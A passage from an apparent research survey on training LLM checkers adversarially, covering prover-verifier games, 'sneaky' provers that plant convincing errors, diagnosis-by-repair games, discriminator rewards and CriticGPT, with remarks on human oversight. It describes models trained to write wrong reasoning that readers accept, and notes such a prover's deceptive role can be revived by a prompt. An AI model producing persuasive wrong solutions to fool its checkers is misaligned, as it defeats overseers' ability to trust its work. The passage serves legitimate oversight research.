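Here π is the player's current strategy and π₀ is its strategy before training. KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, H measures how varied the player's choices are, and τ and c set the weight of each term.

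Juneja and colleagues prove that this game also has at least one equilibrium. But the checker can make mistakes even at equilibrium, because the added terms pull it towards its starting behaviour and towards varied choices.

According to a second theorem, a suitable training method approaches the equilibrium quickly. The argument is that the added terms make each player's utility strongly concave in its own strategy, which roughly means that it has a single peak. This is not enough in a game where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss, because the added terms must also outweigh the players' influence on each other. Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim to find the equilibrium, since training adjusts a model's weights and cannot choose its strategy directly. Still, in one test, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 78.4% without the stabilisers (the entropy term H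 and the special training method).

Both players were Llama-3.1-8B models trained on the MATH dataset. The checker then guided four larger solvers through five sets of problems, with up to five attempts at each step. Juneja and colleagues report an average lead of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the best checker trained without an adversary, but the individual scores in their table give a lead of only 2.3 points. For one solver, Gemma-3-27B, the printed averages differ by 12.6 points, although the largest difference on any benchmark is 6.4, so at least one average must be wrong. They also use the faulty average to support their claim that ordinary checkers begin to harm larger solvers.

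The remaining lead came entirely from the less familiar tests. The adversarial checker led ReST-MCTS by 3.7 to 6.4 points on OlympiadBench, but did not beat it with any of the four solvers on MATH, whose problems are like those used in training. This fits the idea that training against a challenger prepares a checker for unfamiliar errors.

The checker was more valuable as a source of rewards. Juneja and colleagues trained the solver, Gemma-3-12B, with reinforcement learning three times, changing only the reward. Averaged over the five benchmarks, whose problems contained no planted errors, the solver's own accuracy rose from 46.4% to 49.8% with a reward for correct final answers, to 52.5% with ReST-MCTS, and to 56.9% with the adversarial checker.

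The method can mistake a correct step for an error because a program judges each altered step by its similarity to the reference solution. The program compares the wording, names, numbers, and order of operations. If the reference contains 2 × 3 = 6, the program might mark 3 + 3 = 6 as an error, and the checker would then lose reward for accepting correct arithmetic.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the answer

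A checker can reject a wrong solution without understanding what is wrong with it. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces the Hide and Seek Game, which also rewards a useful explanation. One role writes a solution with a hidden error, and the other writes a diagnostic report. A third model, which does not learn, then tries to correct the solution using the report.

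A single formula combines each main goal with a secondary one:

R = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

The diagnosing role is rewarded mainly for judging correctly whether the solution is wrong, and secondarily for repairing it successfully. If the format and length are good, a correct judgement receives a reward of 1 when the repair succeeds and 0.6 when it fails. The role that hides errors receives its highest reward when its answer is wrong and both the diagnosis and the repair fail.

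Zou and colleagues tested whether the trained reports helped five models repair wrong solutions. The models repaired 35.6% to 53.2% of them using their own diagnoses and 65.8% to 70.0% using the trained reports. But the diagnosing role is given the reference answer, which makes it easy to decide whether a solution is wrong, and a report that hinted at the answer would also help the repair. The test also contained only errors from the game's own challenger. The results therefore don't establish that the diagnoses would work on a solver's natural mistakes or on questions with no known answer.

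The comparison of the challengers' errors is more informative. Zou and colleagues also trained a challenger to score well with a fixed scoring model, and 94.6% of its solutions contained an obvious mistake or openly hinted at the error. Simple reinforcement learning for wrong answers often produced sound reasoning with a different number at the end, much like Ikram and colleagues' fudged spoon problem. The challenger trained in the full game avoided both faults in 92.6% of cases. Attempts to repair its errors failed 56.2% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the fixed scorer and 27.4% for simple reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues present the fixed scorer as a version of the prover-verifier game, but the original game trains a new verifier every round, which might have removed the obvious faults.

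### A discriminator without a liar

A checker can also learn alongside the solver without any deliberate errors. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, cut the solver's real chains into slices of about 320 tokens. A second model, the discriminator, marks each slice 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is not. The solver's reward is

R = R_answer + R_slices

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and R_slices is the average mark. The marks let the solver learn even from a problem on which every attempt fails.

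The discriminator learns from two signals. The first rewards it for distinguishing slices of the solver's reasoning from slices of reference solutions. This signal uses the same formula as adv-CoT and has the same drawback. The second rewards it when its marks match whether the final answer is correct. This can penalise it for approving a sound step in a failed solution, such as the correct sum 5 + 5 = 10 after an earlier mistake in Roger's problem.

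| Training of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.3% |
| With a fixed discriminator | 58.6% |
| With a discriminator that keeps learning | 61.3% |

The full method took 19 hours and ordinary reinforcement learning took 16, so extra computing time is unlikely to explain the whole 5-point lead. Each score is an average over three training runs, with ten sets of answers per run, which is more careful than most work in this area.

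Two other experiments also support updating a checker as its solver changes. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the checker lowered results on all five benchmarks. In *V1* (2026), a model that learned to compare its own latest solutions chose better ones than a model trained on solutions prepared before training. Neither study had a model write wrong reasoning on purpose. Some of the benefit attributed to the challenger in adversarial designs may therefore come simply from fresh training material.

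The table compares the designs. The last column covers errors that no role made deliberately.

| Design | Source of wrong reasoning | How the system identifies it | Test on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Sneaky prover, whole solutions | Answer key | The helpful prover's own mistakes |
| Decoupled game | Sneaky translator, whole solutions | Answer key | None |
| SPC | Sneaky generator, one step | Solver never recovers | Mistakes marked by people, and solver accuracy |
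| Adversarial process reward model | Generator, one step | Comparison with a reference | Mistakes marked by people, and solver accuracy |
| Hide and Seek Game | Sneaky role, whole solutions | Answer key | None |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Solver's own chains | Final answer and reference solutions, indirectly | Solver accuracy |

### What a weaker reader gains

These games matter for human oversight because people may have to judge solutions they could not have written. Their approval is useful only if they would reject wrong solutions. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and a reader accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. About 90% of the accepted solutions are then right. If the model learns to write wrong solutions that the reader also accepts 95% of the time, an accepted solution is no more likely to be right than one picked at random. The reader can't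 detect this change from the solutions alone, so someone has to test the reader with wrong solutions that look convincing and count how many the reader accepts.

A sneaky prover can supply many such tests. In the prover-verifier game, these tests also force the helpful prover to write in a way that a wrong solution can't easily imitate. This helped the contractors, who had received no adversarial training themselves. Unlike a judge in a debate, they saw one solution at a time and had no opponent to point out its flaws. But they judged only grade-school mathematics, and it is unknown whether the effect extends to research or long computer programs.

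It is also unclear how weak a checker can be. In *TraceForge* (2026), a critic smaller than its opponent learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps and gave the opponent nothing to learn from, so the critic had to be at least as large. Kirchner and colleagues found the opposite, but their verifier had to judge correctness. The critic in *TraceForge* had to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning, and superficial clues to the source may be enough for that.

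People can also use a trained checker directly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to comment on errors in code. Contractors planted most of the bugs used in its training and were asked to confirm that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

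As with Seirênes, the training also produces a model that is good at misleading others. Releasing only the helpful prover might not remove this risk, because both provers in the original game share one set of weights, so a changed prompt could bring back the sneaky role.

### Errors that no challenger finds

A challenger can strengthen a checker only against errors that the challenger can write. Juneja and colleagues found that their checker repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, the solver applied the alternating series test, which requires terms that switch between positive and negative, to a series whose terms did not. They suspect that their generator was too weak to invent such errors. In another test, a larger generator improved solver accuracy more than a larger checker did.

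Training a critic on poor planted errors can make it less accurate. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three ways to train a critic on the same problems and solutions. When a model planted the errors, the critic's accuracy at critiquing and correcting solutions fell to 49.0% as the training set grew to 170,000 examples. With a contrastive method, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.3% over the same range. The planted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables, so more examples gave the critic more practice at the same few kinds of mistakes.

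Since planted and natural errors can differ so much, results on natural errors deserve the most weight, and several are encouraging. Kirchner's later verifiers were better at picking the helpful prover's correct solutions from balanced sets of correct and incorrect ones. SPC improved on all three sets of natural mistakes, although it caught fewer of the errors in DeltaBench. For code with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's comments to other contractors' comments in 63% of cases. These bugs were probably easier to find than average, because a person had already found each one.

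In the closest thing to a direct comparison, McAleese and colleagues also found that critics trained on unmodified code performed worse than those trained on code with planted bugs. But raters agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, where nobody knew in advance what the critic should find. Planted bugs may have helped mainly because their location was known, which made the ratings more reliable. This advantage should be smaller in mathematics, where an answer key already identifies most failed solutions, although the key doesn't locate the wrong step.
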